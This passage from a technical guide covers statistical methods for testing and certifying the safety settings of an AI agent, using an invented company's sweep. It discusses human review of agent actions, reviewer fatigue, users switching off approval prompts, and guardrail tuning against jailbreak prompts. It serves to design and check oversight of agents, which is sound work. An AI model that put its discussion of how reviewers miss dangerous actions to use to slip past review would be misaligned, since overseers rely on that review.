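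The study can't provide the fatigue curve that Turan's model needs. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the study didn't directly measure any tester's decline, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others in speed or care. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group, so the precision of the 5% is unknown. Above all, the study didn't vary the escalation rate, so it doesn't show that asking less often would have made anyone more careful.

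As a rough calculation, suppose the number of requests causes such a decline, and reviewers catch 17% of dangerous actions when the agent asks rarely but 5% when it asks about everything. If the actions scored as riskiest include a share s of all the dangerous ones, reviewing only those catches 17% × s, which is better than reviewing everything if s is above 5/17, or 29%. Even a mediocre risk score might achieve this, so a middle setting could well be safest. But at least 83% of the dangerous actions would still get past the reviewer, so the company would gain more from a good checking model than from the ideal escalation rate.

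Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same thing but has other explanations. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which code to trust. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more closely, or plans may need changing more often.

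People can also respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically. It concludes that too many uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. A sweep with paid reviewers who can't turn the prompts off would miss this effect and make high escalation rates look safer than they are.

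The company's stand-in program would reproduce neither effect, so a sweep that uses it can't show a trough caused by fatigue. Using employees as reviewers solves this, but each reviewer's decisions then form a cluster. If each employee works at several escalation rates, differences between employees cancel, but fatigue from a busy session can carry over into the next one. The company should therefore randomise the order of the rates and leave a break between sessions.

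### The lowest risk at a required completion rate

The agent may not be useful enough at the safest setting. Suppose the company's managers want the lowest unsafe-action rate among settings where the agent completes at least 75% of its tasks.

| Escalation rate (invented) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 78% | 74% | 68% | 58% |

A quadratic fitted to these figures falls to 75% at an escalation rate of 47%, so the unconstrained optimum of 52% narrowly violates the constraint. Keeping to 47% raises the predicted unsafe-action rate only slightly, from 6.9% to 7.0%.

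The completion rate is also an estimate, so if the fitted value is exactly 75%, the true value is about as likely to be below the requirement as above it. The company could instead require the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit to be at least 75%. With 400 runs per level, this lowers the highest acceptable escalation rate to about 36%, where the predicted unsafe-action rate is 7.6%, 0.6 percentage points higher than under the original requirement.

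With two settings, an evaluator can draw contour maps of both outcomes on the same axes, as Box and Wilson did, and look for the safest point in the region where enough tasks succeed. With more settings, a program can search the fitted surfaces for that point. The safest point often lies on the edge of the region rather than at a stationary point, so the evaluator needs precise estimates near the edge as well as at the centre.

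No escalation rate in this sweep comes close to meeting the 4% limit in the company's plan, so the company would have to combine escalation with other safeguards. It would also have to test the exact combination it chose, because a setting such as 36% comes from a fitted curve, and the agent has never been tested at that setting.

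## Multiple comparisons and certifying settings against a risk limit

A threshold of 0.05 limits the risk of a false positive in a single test, but a sweep involves many tests. The invented company's factorial design estimates five main effects and ten two-way interactions. If none of these 15 effects is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Comparing all 16 configurations with each other adds 120 tests, one for each pair. If all 16 were equally safe, about six pairs would still differ significantly on average.

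An evaluator can limit one of two error rates. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the positive results, and that share counts as zero when there are no positive results.

### Three corrections on one list of p-values

Suppose the company's 15 tests give the p-values below, six of which are under 0.05. The last three columns each show one method's thresholds, in bold where the effect counts as real under that method.

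| Effect (invented) | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: checking model | 0.0004 | **0.0033** | **0.0033** | **0.0033** |
| A: escalation threshold | 0.0035 | 0.0033 | **0.0036** | **0.0067** |
| C: safety instructions | 0.0090 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | **0.0100** |
| B: network access | 0.0150 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | **0.0133** |
| A × B | 0.0160 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | **0.0167** |
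| C × E | 0.0410 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |
| Nine others | 0.11 or more | – | – | – |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here 15. Each effect that isn't real then has at most a 0.05/15 chance of passing. The chance that any of these effects passes is at most the sum of their chances, so it can't exceed 5%, however the tests depend on each other. Only the checking model's effect passes the corrected threshold.

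*Holm's procedure* compares the p-values, smallest first, with 0.05/15, 0.05/14, 0.05/13 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The checking model and the escalation threshold pass. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%, because if m of the effects aren't real, Holm's threshold is at most 0.05/m when it first reaches one of them, and the chance that any of the m has a p-value that small is at most 5%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) notes that Holm's procedure always accepts everything Bonferroni accepts, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

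The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the false discovery rate instead. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/15, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts that effect and all those with smaller p-values. Here the largest k is 5, so the procedure accepts five effects, including network access, whose p-value is above its own threshold. The guarantee holds for independent tests, and the effect estimates from a balanced factorial are close to independent. Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter version, is valid under any dependence because it divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.3. It would accept only the effect of the checking model.

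### Comparing every configuration with the baseline

The company may only want to know which configurations are safer than the baseline. With 16 configurations, that takes 15 comparisons instead of 120. All 15 use the same baseline runs, so if those runs happen to go badly, every other configuration looks safer. *Dunnett's test* accounts for this overlap, which Bonferroni ignores, by calculating how large the biggest of the 15 differences would get by chance.

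| Comparisons among 16 configurations | Standard errors needed for significance | Runs of each to detect a fall from 8% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 1.96 | 1,055 |
| 15 with the baseline, Dunnett | 2.83 | 1,810 |
| 15 with the baseline, Bonferroni | 2.94 | 1,920 |
| All 120 pairs, Bonferroni | 3.53 | 2,570 |

The figures assume 80% power and equal numbers of runs. Making fewer comparisons saves far more runs here than choosing a better correction. Dunnett's test relies on a normal approximation, so it is unsuitable when each configuration has few unsafe runs.

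### Which error matters

In a screening sweep, a false positive wastes some runs at the next stage, while a missed effect can lead the company to drop a useful safeguard. Limiting the false discovery rate is a reasonable compromise between these two errors. A safety claim requires controlling the family-wise error rate, because the company deploys only one configuration, and if even one is wrongly certified as safe, the company may choose it.

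A low false discovery rate doesn't protect a company that chooses whichever approved configuration completes the most tasks. Suppose a procedure always approves 20 configurations, exactly one of which is unsafe. Its false discovery rate is 5%, but its family-wise error rate is 100%. If the unsafe configuration is the least restrictive, it probably completes the most tasks, in which case the company will choose it every time.

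In one example, Farzaneh and Simeone describe a method that chooses among 100 prompts for classifying film reviews, with a false discovery rate of at most 10%, and then deploys the shortest approved prompt. The 10% limit applies to the approved prompts as a group, and the method assumes that shorter prompts tend to be less reliable, so the risk for the shortest one could be higher.

### The case against correcting everything

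Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. With 1,440 runs on each side, the company has a 91% chance of detecting a fall from 8% to 5% without a correction, but only 63% with Bonferroni over 15 tests. For a fall from 4% to 2.5%, the correction lowers the chance from 62% to 25%.

The number of tests to correct for is also partly arbitrary. The company could count only the 15 effects on safety, or add the effects on completed tasks and cost, or include last year's sweep. It should specify in the plan which tests it will group together, before it sees any p-values. If it treats the five main effects as one group and the interactions as exploratory, the threshold for a main effect is 0.01 and the power to detect the fall from 8% to 5% is 76%.

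A deeper objection is that hardly any setting has an effect of exactly zero. If so, there are few false positives in the strict sense, and the main danger is getting an effect's size or direction wrong. A hierarchical model addresses this through partial pooling, which pulls noisy estimates towards zero. Suppose the ten interactions each have a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and their estimates typically lie 2.2 points from zero. Noise accounts for 1.8² = 3.24 of the 2.2² = 4.84 in squared distance, which leaves a third for real differences. An estimate of 4 points then shrinks to about 1.3, with an uncertainty of about 1 point. That interaction would be significant in an uncorrected test (p = 0.03) but not after a Bonferroni correction, while under the hierarchical model it is probably real but small.

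Badly chosen priors can hide a real effect, as in the HiBayES example, but that risk may be acceptable for screening. When approving a configuration for deployment, however, false positives are a practical danger because many candidates may actually exceed the risk limit.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a setting as a multiple-testing problem. The method takes a finished model and a list of candidate settings, and works in four steps.

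1. The evaluator fixes a risk limit and an acceptable probability of error, such as 5%.
2. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the limit. The evaluator computes a p-value from the test data.
3. A procedure with family-wise control decides which null hypotheses to reject. The candidates that pass form the certified set.
4. The evaluator may deploy any member of the set. If the set is empty, the evaluator deploys nothing.

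The evaluator can choose within the certified set by any criterion, even one measured on the same data. Family-wise control means that, with at least 95% probability, the set contains no configuration above the limit. In that case every choice from the set is within the limit, so the method of choosing cannot raise the probability of error above 5%. The company could pick the configuration that completes the most tasks, or change its mind a month later, without a new correction.

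Suppose the limit is 5% instead of the 4% in the company's plan, to keep the numbers round. Testing each of 16 candidate settings on 200 different tasks uses the whole budget of 3,200 runs. A candidate's exact binomial p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of unsafe runs if its true unsafe rate were 5%.

| Unsafe runs in 200 | p-value against a 5% limit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 |
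| 3 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.062 |

A single configuration that the company fixed in advance passes with up to 4 unsafe runs. With 16 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/16 ≈ 0.003, so each may have at most 2 unsafe runs. If a configuration's true rate is 2%, its chance of passing falls from about 63% to about 24%. Restoring the 63% chance would take about 380 runs of each candidate, or about 6,100 in total. Holm's procedure hardly helps, because it would allow a third unsafe run only after 11 other candidates had passed.

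Skipping the correction saves runs but raises the chance of certifying a setting wrongly. If all 16 candidates had a true rate of 5%, at least one would meet the uncorrected allowance of 4 unsafe runs about 35% of the time. With the corrected allowance of 2, this falls to 4%. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, where they tuned a language model to run faster without losing much accuracy. One of their comparison methods tested each setting separately, with no correction, and chose the fastest that passed. It broke the accuracy limit more than the permitted 10% of the time, while the methods with family-wise control did not.

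In another experiment, Farzaneh and Simeone chose among 12 configurations of an image classifier, with a limit of 20% errors and a permitted failure probability of 20%. Picking the configuration with the fewest observed errors broke the limit in 53% of test runs, against 3% for Learn then Test. The difference is less dramatic than it looks, because by their description it has to come from the runs where Learn then Test certified nothing. They also chose within the certified set by fewest observed errors, and the configuration with the fewest errors always has the smallest p-value, so the two methods make the same choice whenever Learn then Test certifies anything. The company would also benefit when some configurations are certified, because it chooses by completed tasks and the certified set can exclude a useful but risky configuration.

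The formula for the p-value also affects how many runs are needed to certify a setting. Farzaneh and Simeone's experiment used a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1 but doesn't account for how rare failures are. Against a 5% limit, 200 runs without a single unsafe action give a p-value of 0.37, and it would take 600 such runs to reach 0.05, compared with 59 for the exact binomial test. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studied rules that let a language model answer only when a confidence score is high enough. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, a Hoeffding bound certified 51 and a bound that uses the variance of the errors certified 72.

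### Testing from strict to lax

The Bonferroni correction treats all candidates alike, although an evaluator usually has some idea of which are safest. *Fixed-sequence testing* uses that knowledge. The evaluator orders the candidates before seeing the test data, normally from strictest to most permissive, then tests each in turn at the full 0.05 threshold and stops at the first one that fails.

The procedure can certify an unsafe configuration only if it certifies the first unsafe one in the order, because if that one fails, the procedure never reaches the ones after it. The chance of certifying that first unsafe configuration is at most 5%, so the family-wise error rate is also at most 5%.

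The next table uses the same 5% limit and 200 runs per configuration. It shows the chance of certifying each of the first five configurations in the order, assuming that results for different configurations are independent.

| Place in the order (invented) | True unsafe-action rate | Bonferroni, 16 candidates | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 68% | 95% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 42% | 77% |
| 3 | 2% | 24% | 49% |
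| 4 | 2.5% | 12% | 21% |
| 5 | 3% | 6% | 6% |

The fixed sequence roughly doubles the chance of certifying the third configuration, but it has no advantage by the fifth, because each configuration can be certified only if all the earlier ones pass. If an unsafe configuration comes first, the procedure will probably certify nothing.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, which share the 5%. With two starting points, each sequence uses a threshold of 0.025, and the allowance falls from 4 unsafe runs to 3. This suits the company because its five settings have no single obvious order. Tightening network access may or may not be safer than adding a checking model, so the company could start one sequence with each.

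The same idea works for a single numerical threshold. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) starts with very short lists of recommendations and lengthens them until the data no longer show that the share of bad ones is below the limit. Stopping at the first failure is essential. An evaluator who instead checks every threshold and takes the most permissive one that looks acceptable has many chances to pick one that passed only by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, give an exact example where such a rule exceeds its error target even though the test data come from the same distribution as later use.

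The first test also needs enough data to make passing possible. Kotte's procedure starts with the highest confidence threshold that leaves at least 20 answers. With exactly 20, the Hoeffding bound is at least 27% even if every answer is correct, so the threshold fails a 10% target and testing ends before reaching thresholds with more data. Some of the combinations that Kotte couldn't certify may have failed for this reason, although many also had error rates well above the target. The company avoids this problem by giving every configuration the same number of runs.

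### Several outcomes and Pareto testing

The company may have more than one limit, such as an unsafe-action rate below 5% and a completion rate above 70%. The null hypothesis for each configuration is then that it breaks at least one limit, and the p-value is the larger of the p-values from the two separate tests. Having two limits requires no further correction, because a configuration that breaks one of them can pass only if the test for that limit gives a false positive.

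Certifying that a setting meets the limit on one outcome does not ensure that it meets the limit on another. Farzaneh and Simeone simulated a wireless network with two classes of users and set a limit on the average delay for each class. When they certified only the first class's delay, the chosen configuration exceeded the second class's limit in 83% of runs. When they certified only the second class's delay, it exceeded the first class's limit in 87%. Testing both together kept both delays within their limits.

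*Pareto testing*, which Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced, reduces the number of candidates before testing them. It uses one part of the data to find the *Pareto frontier*, the configurations that no other configuration beats on one outcome without doing worse on another. It uses the same part to order them from most to least likely to meet the limits, then runs a fixed-sequence test in that order on the rest of the data. Because the two parts don't overlap, a poor order can reduce the test's power but can't invalidate its result.

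The main experiment on Pareto testing had 6,480 combinations of three settings that reduce the computation a language model needs. With a permitted error of 10%, Bonferroni would have required a p-value of about 0.000015 or lower to certify any one combination. Pareto testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by the other methods with family-wise control on all five text-classification tasks. Ordering all the candidates by safety alone did less well because it tested settings that were no safer than others but needed more computation.

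For an agent, the method also saves runs, because the second stage only has to run the configurations on the frontier. The company could use 800 runs to test each of its 16 configurations 50 times. If six configurations are on the frontier, each can get 400 of the remaining 2,400 runs. A configuration then passes the 5% limit if at most 12 of its 400 runs are unsafe. A configuration with a true unsafe rate of 2%, tested third after configurations at 1% and 1.5%, has about a 93% chance of certification, compared with 24% under Bonferroni with the same budget.

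That figure assumes the first stage gets the frontier and the order right. With 50 runs, a configuration with a 2% rate of unsafe runs produces one on average and one with a 4% rate produces two, so mistakes are likely. The company can reduce them by combining the first-stage counts with what it already knows, such as the main effects from its factorial experiment.

The final check in the company's plan is the simplest fixed sequence, with only one configuration. The company could give itself a fallback by testing a stricter configuration first and the preferred one second, both at the 0.05 threshold. If only the stricter one passed, the company could still deploy it. This would require a second set of runs, and if the stricter configuration failed by chance, the company couldn't certify the preferred one.

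### What the guarantee assumes

The 5% is the chance that a sweep certifies an unsafe configuration. The chance that a particular certified configuration is unsafe is different, because it also depends on how many good candidates there were. Suppose only one sweep in ten contains a safe configuration, and those sweeps certify one 24% of the time. Then 1,000 sweeps would produce 24 correct certificates, plus up to 45 false ones from sweeps where every candidate was unsafe. Most of the false certificates would be for configurations only slightly over the limit, since a configuration with an 8% rate of unsafe runs has 4 or fewer in 200 only about once in 3,700 attempts.

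The p-values are valid if tasks are independent draws from the work the agent will do after deployment. Suppose the company ran 50 tasks four times each, and repeats of a task always ended the same way. A configuration with a true rate of 5% would then have 4 or fewer unsafe runs 28% of the time, compared with 2.6% for 200 independent tasks. Different configurations can be tested on the same tasks, because Bonferroni, Holm and fixed-sequence testing all allow the p-values to depend on each other. But a certification may not hold for a different kind of task. When Kotte moved certified thresholds to other datasets, 14 of 16 no longer met their risk targets.

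The guarantee applies to the rate the judge measures. If the judge misses 10% of unsafe runs and raises no false alarms, a true rate of 5% appears as 4.5%, so the company has to test against 4.5%. A single configuration is then allowed at most 3 unsafe runs in 200, down from 4.

Finally, the candidates and their order can't depend on the test data. They can come from a pilot, a fitted response surface or an engineer's guess, as long as the company settles them before the test. If a configuration fails with 6 unsafe runs and an engineer adjusts the safety instructions to prevent those unsafe actions, the new version has to be tested on new tasks. On the old ones, it would pass partly because the engineer had already seen where the previous version failed.

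## Stopping early and shifting runs during a sweep

The tests in the last section assume that the company fixes the number of runs in advance and analyses the results once. In practice, evaluators watch results arrive and are tempted to stop when the answer looks clear or to move runs from poor configurations to promising ones. Both can save much of the budget, but they also raise the risk of error when used with ordinary tests.

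### What repeated checking does to a p-value

Suppose the checking model has no effect, but the company tests for an effect several times as the runs come in and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. Each test is called a *look*. Course slides from SISCER (2023), a summer institute in medical statistics, give the resulting false-positive rates for equally spaced looks.

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Unlimited |
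|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 19.3% | 24.8% | 100% |

Ten independent tests would give 40%, but successive looks share most of their data, so the rate rises more slowly.

Stopping early can also lead the company to approve an unsafe configuration during certification. With a 5% limit, a configuration passes the exact binomial test if it has no unsafe runs in 59, one in 93, two in 124, three in 153 or four in 181. If the true rate is exactly 5%, an evaluator who checks after every run and stops at the first pass will approve the configuration about 12% of the time within 200 runs, compared with 2.6% for a single test after 200 runs.

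### Stricter thresholds for planned looks

A *group-sequential* test allows a planned number of looks at the data and lowers the significance threshold at each to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, gives the two best-known sets of thresholds for five looks.

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 |
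| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 | 0.0228 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early, while O'Brien and Fleming's keep the threshold for the last test close to that of an ordinary single test. Detecting a fall from 8% to 5% with 90% power takes 1,410 runs of each configuration with a single look. With three looks, Pocock's method needs up to 1,620 runs but averages about 1,020 if the fall is real. O'Brien and Fleming's needs up to 1,430 and averages about 1,130 in the same case.

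Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated effect, because a comparison stops when chance has made the difference look large. In one of the chapter's simulations, the true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, but the average estimate in trials that reached significance was 0.53.

Some methods save much more by accepting a less precise answer. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, cut the cost of scoring 206 image-and-text models by 80% by stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops at a similar precision. It removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine tests, with little change in the scores. But a margin of 2.5 points is too wide for the company's 4% limit, because it can't separate a configuration at 2% from one at 6%. Pilditch's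 tool samples more cautiously when the estimated rate is below 1%, to avoid stopping before a rare event appears. The nine tests didn't trigger this safeguard, since their lowest rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Group-sequential tests require the company to plan when it will check the results. An *e-process* lets it check after every run, and measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

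Suppose the null hypothesis is that the unsafe-action rate is 5% or more. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each run, bets 57% of their current money that the run will be safe. The bet pays the odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 5%, so a safe run wins 1/19 of the stake. A safe run therefore multiplies the gambler's money by 1.03, and an unsafe run multiplies it by 0.43.

| Run (invented) | Result | Fortune |
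|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | $1.03 |
| 2 | safe | $1.06 |
| 3 | unsafe | $0.46 |
| 4 | safe | $0.47 |
| 5 to 131 | all safe | $20.06 |

At a true rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.03 + 0.05 × 0.43 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At higher rates the gambler loses on average. In either case, the chance that the fortune ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise a gambler who quit at $20 would profit on average. The company can therefore reject the null hypothesis whenever the fortune reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of error however often it checks the results. The gambler may also change the stake during the test, as long as each stake is set before its run.

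*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that this flexibility reduces power. Without any unsafe runs, the gambler needs 102 runs to reach $20, whereas the exact test needs 59, and it takes about 29 safe runs to make up for the loss from each unsafe one. If a configuration's true rate is 2%, the fortune reaches $20 within 200 runs about 51% of the time, while a single exact test after 200 runs passes the configuration 63% of the time. But if the fortune is $11 after 200 runs, the company can continue, which the exact test doesn't allow.

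The gambler can also bet on which of two configurations will do better on the next task. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses such bets to rank models while an evaluation is still running. In a simulation with six equally good models and 200 looks at the data, standard methods produced at least one false result about the ranking in 30% to 51% of repetitions, compared with 1.6% for the betting method.

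The savings depend on how far apart the candidates' scores are. On the exam benchmark MMLU, finding the top three of 395 models took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models scored far below the top three. Finding the top three among only the twenty best models took 31%. A company comparing a shortlist of good configurations can expect savings closer to the second case.

### Dropping the worst half

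*Successive halving* gives every configuration a few runs, drops the worse half, and spends the same total number of runs on the survivors in the next round. The company could divide its 2,880 remaining runs this way.

| Round | Configurations | New runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 72 |
| 4 | 4 | 144 |
| 5 | 2 | 288 |

The two remaining configurations each end up with 558 runs. Giving all 32 configurations that many would take 17,856 runs, so halving avoids 84% of those runs.

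The risk is greatest in the first round. Suppose one configuration has a true unsafe-action rate of 2% and the other 31 have 6%. The safest one has about a 26% chance of exactly one unsafe run in its first 18. If that happens, it is more likely than not to finish in the worse half, since about ten of the others will have had no unsafe runs. Overall, the company drops its safest configuration in the first round about 19% of the time, and later rounds would not reveal the mistake. Ranking by the unsafe-action rate alone would also favour the strictest configurations, so the company would have to consider completed tasks when deciding which to drop.

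Successive halving is one approach to *best-arm identification*, the problem of finding the best of several options by sampling them (an "arm" is the lever of a slot machine). Other methods drop an option only when the data show, at a stated confidence, that another is better. This makes them less likely to drop a good configuration because of bad luck in early runs, but they need far more runs. Even if the data are tested only once, distinguishing 2% from 6% after a Bonferroni correction for 31 comparisons takes about 470 runs of each configuration for a 50% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 15,000 runs in total, five times what the company has left. Arviv and colleagues also object that best-arm methods often use up their budget before they reach the desired reliability.

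### Bayesian optimisation

Halving treats each configuration separately, although similar configurations often have similar results. *Bayesian optimisation* uses that similarity by fitting a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of every configuration, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The evaluator then uses a rule to pick the next configuration, favouring those with a good prediction or a very uncertain one, and refits the surrogate after each trial. The method suits numerical settings such as the escalation rate, where neighbouring values should give similar results.

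The surrogate has to allow for noise in the results. Suppose it predicts an unsafe-action rate of 6% for an untested configuration, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and the company then sees no unsafe actions in 20 runs. At the predicted rate, a result from 20 runs has a standard error of about 5.3 points, so its weight should be only 2²/(2² + 5.3²) ≈ 0.12, and the prediction should fall from 6% to about 5.3%. If the surrogate treated the result as exact, it would predict a rate of 0%, and the next runs would go to similar configurations because of a result that may be luck.

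Farzaneh and Simeone note that the guarantees for successive halving are about finding a nearly best candidate, and that neither successive halving nor Bayesian optimisation guarantees that the chosen candidate meets a risk limit.

### A search over guardrails with ten prompts

Abdulkadir, who tested the grid of 48 guardrail configurations described earlier, also searched the same 48 with Optuna, a program that automates this kind of tuning. Each of 24 trials scored a configuration on 10 malware requests, 10 jailbreak prompts and 10 harmless prompts. The score, which the search tried to minimise, was

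0.4 × malware success + 0.4 × jailbreak success + 0.1 × harmless prompts with a flagged reply + 0.1 × response time (rescaled).

Abdulkadir then rescored the best five configurations on 50 prompts of each kind. The paper reports that the search rediscovered the best configurations in the grid with roughly a tenth of the evaluations. That count excludes the rescoring. The grid used 7,200 replies, the trials 720 and the rescoring 750, so the full search used about a fifth as many replies as the grid.

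A score from ten prompts is very noisy. With typical rates from the grid, and leaving out response time, its standard error is

√(0.4² × 0.47 × 0.53/10 + 0.4² × 0.93 × 0.07/10 + 0.1² × 0.30 × 0.70/10) ≈ 0.07.

By the same formula, the 47 configurations in the published grid score between 0.54 and 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.037. The noise is therefore about twice as large as the differences the search was meant to detect. Using the same ten prompts in every trial would cancel out their shared difficulty and might halve the noise, but the noise would still be about as large as those differences. One changed reply to a malware request moves the ten-prompt score by 0.04, which is the gap between the best configuration in the grid and the 23rd.

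Trying a good configuration was easy, because 24 configurations drawn at random from the 48 would include at least one of the top five 97.5% of the time. It is harder to tell from ten prompts which configurations are good.

The search could plausibly find the "mild" filter. This filter appears in 11 of the 12 best configurations in the grid, and configurations with it average 0.556, against 0.631 with no filter. The search's best trial also used it. But all 16 configurations with this filter score between 0.540 and 0.576, and even a 50-prompt score has a standard error of about 0.03 if the prompts are independent, so the rescoring couldn't show which safety texts work best with the filter. "Finding the best grid configurations" can therefore mean little more than finding the right filter. Even that result is uncertain because the classifier behind the filter also judged the replies.

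### Moving runs without losing the guarantee

*Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2025) combines a search with a valid certificate. It replaces the p-values in Learn then Test with betting fortunes, one for each candidate. In each round, the procedure usually tests the uncertified candidate with the largest fortune, but sometimes picks one at random. It then updates only that candidate's fortune. The evaluator can stop at any time and still keep the family-wise error rate below the chosen level.

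With 16 candidates and a 5% error rate, a Bonferroni correction raises the target fortune from $20 to $320. With the bet described above, a configuration with a true unsafe-action rate of 2% needs about 480 runs on average to reach $320. Giving all 16 candidates that many would take about 7,700 runs, so the method is practical only because weak candidates receive few runs. A safe configuration that falls behind after an unlucky start stays in the pool, and the random picks give it a chance to recover.

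In one experiment by Zecchin and colleagues, a procedure divided 5,000 test rounds among 20 control policies for a simulated robot. It certified 32% of the reliable policies when it assigned rounds at random, and 85% when it mostly assigned them to the policies with the strongest evidence of reliability so far. Farzaneh and Simeone report a similar gain for 20 configurations of a wireless network. In about 150 rounds, the adaptive method found half as many reliable configurations as standard Learn then Test found in 2,000.

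These comparisons probably overstate the savings for a company that would otherwise use a good fixed test. In the robot experiment, the non-adaptive version also used betting fortunes, which have less power at a fixed number of runs than a test designed for that number. The network comparison compares half of a result with a method that reports nothing until its last round.

### What adaptive designs fail to measure

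Adaptive designs find a good configuration sooner because they stop testing bad ones, but the bad ones are needed to measure what each setting does. Suppose the first round of successive halving drops all 16 configurations that lack the checking model. The company then has only 288 runs without the checking model, and the standard error of its main effect is about 1.7 points, compared with 0.9 in the fixed factorial. Matching the factorial's precision would take about three and a half times as many runs. Estimates of interactions are also less precise, because some combinations of settings get very few runs.

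Stopping early also biases the estimates. A configuration dropped after unlucky results gets no further runs to correct its score, so dropped configurations look worse on average than they are. If the developer updates the model halfway through the sweep, the remaining configurations have runs from both versions, while those already dropped have runs only from the old one.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed tests for auditors who look for weak points and choose each new case based on earlier results. Such an audit can show that a system fails on some group of cases, sometimes after only 20 observations, but it can't estimate average performance because the auditor deliberately picks hard cases. The company should therefore use the results to choose which configurations to test, but draw the tasks at random.

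### A fixed stage, then an adaptive one

The company can use a fixed design to learn what the settings do and an adaptive one to choose among the best combinations.

| Part of the budget (invented) | Runs | How the company uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 320 | already complete |
| Fixed stage | 1,440 | 45 runs of each of the 32 configurations |
| Adaptive stage | 640 | 40 runs of each of 8 configurations, then 80 more of the best 4 |
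| Final check | 800 | one configuration, on new tasks |

The fixed stage runs the earlier balanced factorial on half as many tasks, which raises the standard error of a main effect from about 0.9 points to about 1.3. The company fits a model to all 1,440 runs and uses its predictions to shortlist the eight configurations that should complete the most tasks within the 4% limit. One unlucky run is less likely to eliminate a safe configuration this way, because every run contributes to the estimate of each main effect.

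In the adaptive stage, all shortlisted configurations attempt the same tasks, which the fixed stage didn't use. The four finalists end up with 165 runs each, compared with 90 if the company had split all 2,880 runs evenly. The company then applies the selection rule in its plan. It must register the rules for shortlisting and dropping configurations before the first run.

In the final check of 800 new runs, a configuration with a true unsafe-action rate of 2% would pass a single exact test against the 4% limit about 94% of the time if the runs were independent. The company could instead bet against the 4% limit after every run and stop when the fortune reaches $20, which would take about 470 runs on average for the same configuration. The configuration would then be somewhat less likely to pass within the 800 runs. The company has to choose between the two tests before the check begins.

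## Why the best-looking setting is overrated, and how to correct for it

When the adaptive stage ends, the invented company has four finalists and a measured unsafe-action rate for each. The measured rate of the one it picks is probably lower than its true rate, because good luck helped that configuration get picked. This bias, called the *winner's curse*, arises whenever someone keeps the best of several noisy scores, even if the tasks, runs and judge are all sound. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that James Smith and Robert Winkler studied the bias in 2006 under the name "optimizer's curse".

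### How much of the lead is luck

Suppose that 16 configurations all have a true unsafe-action rate of 8%, and the company runs each one 200 times. Each measured rate has a standard error of 1.9 points. The lowest of 16 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.77 standard errors below zero, so the best configuration should show a rate of about

8 − 1.77 × 1.9 ≈ 4.6%.

Counting whole unsafe runs instead of using the normal curve gives 4.8%. Each of the 16 rates is unbiased on its own, but picking the lowest introduces bias.

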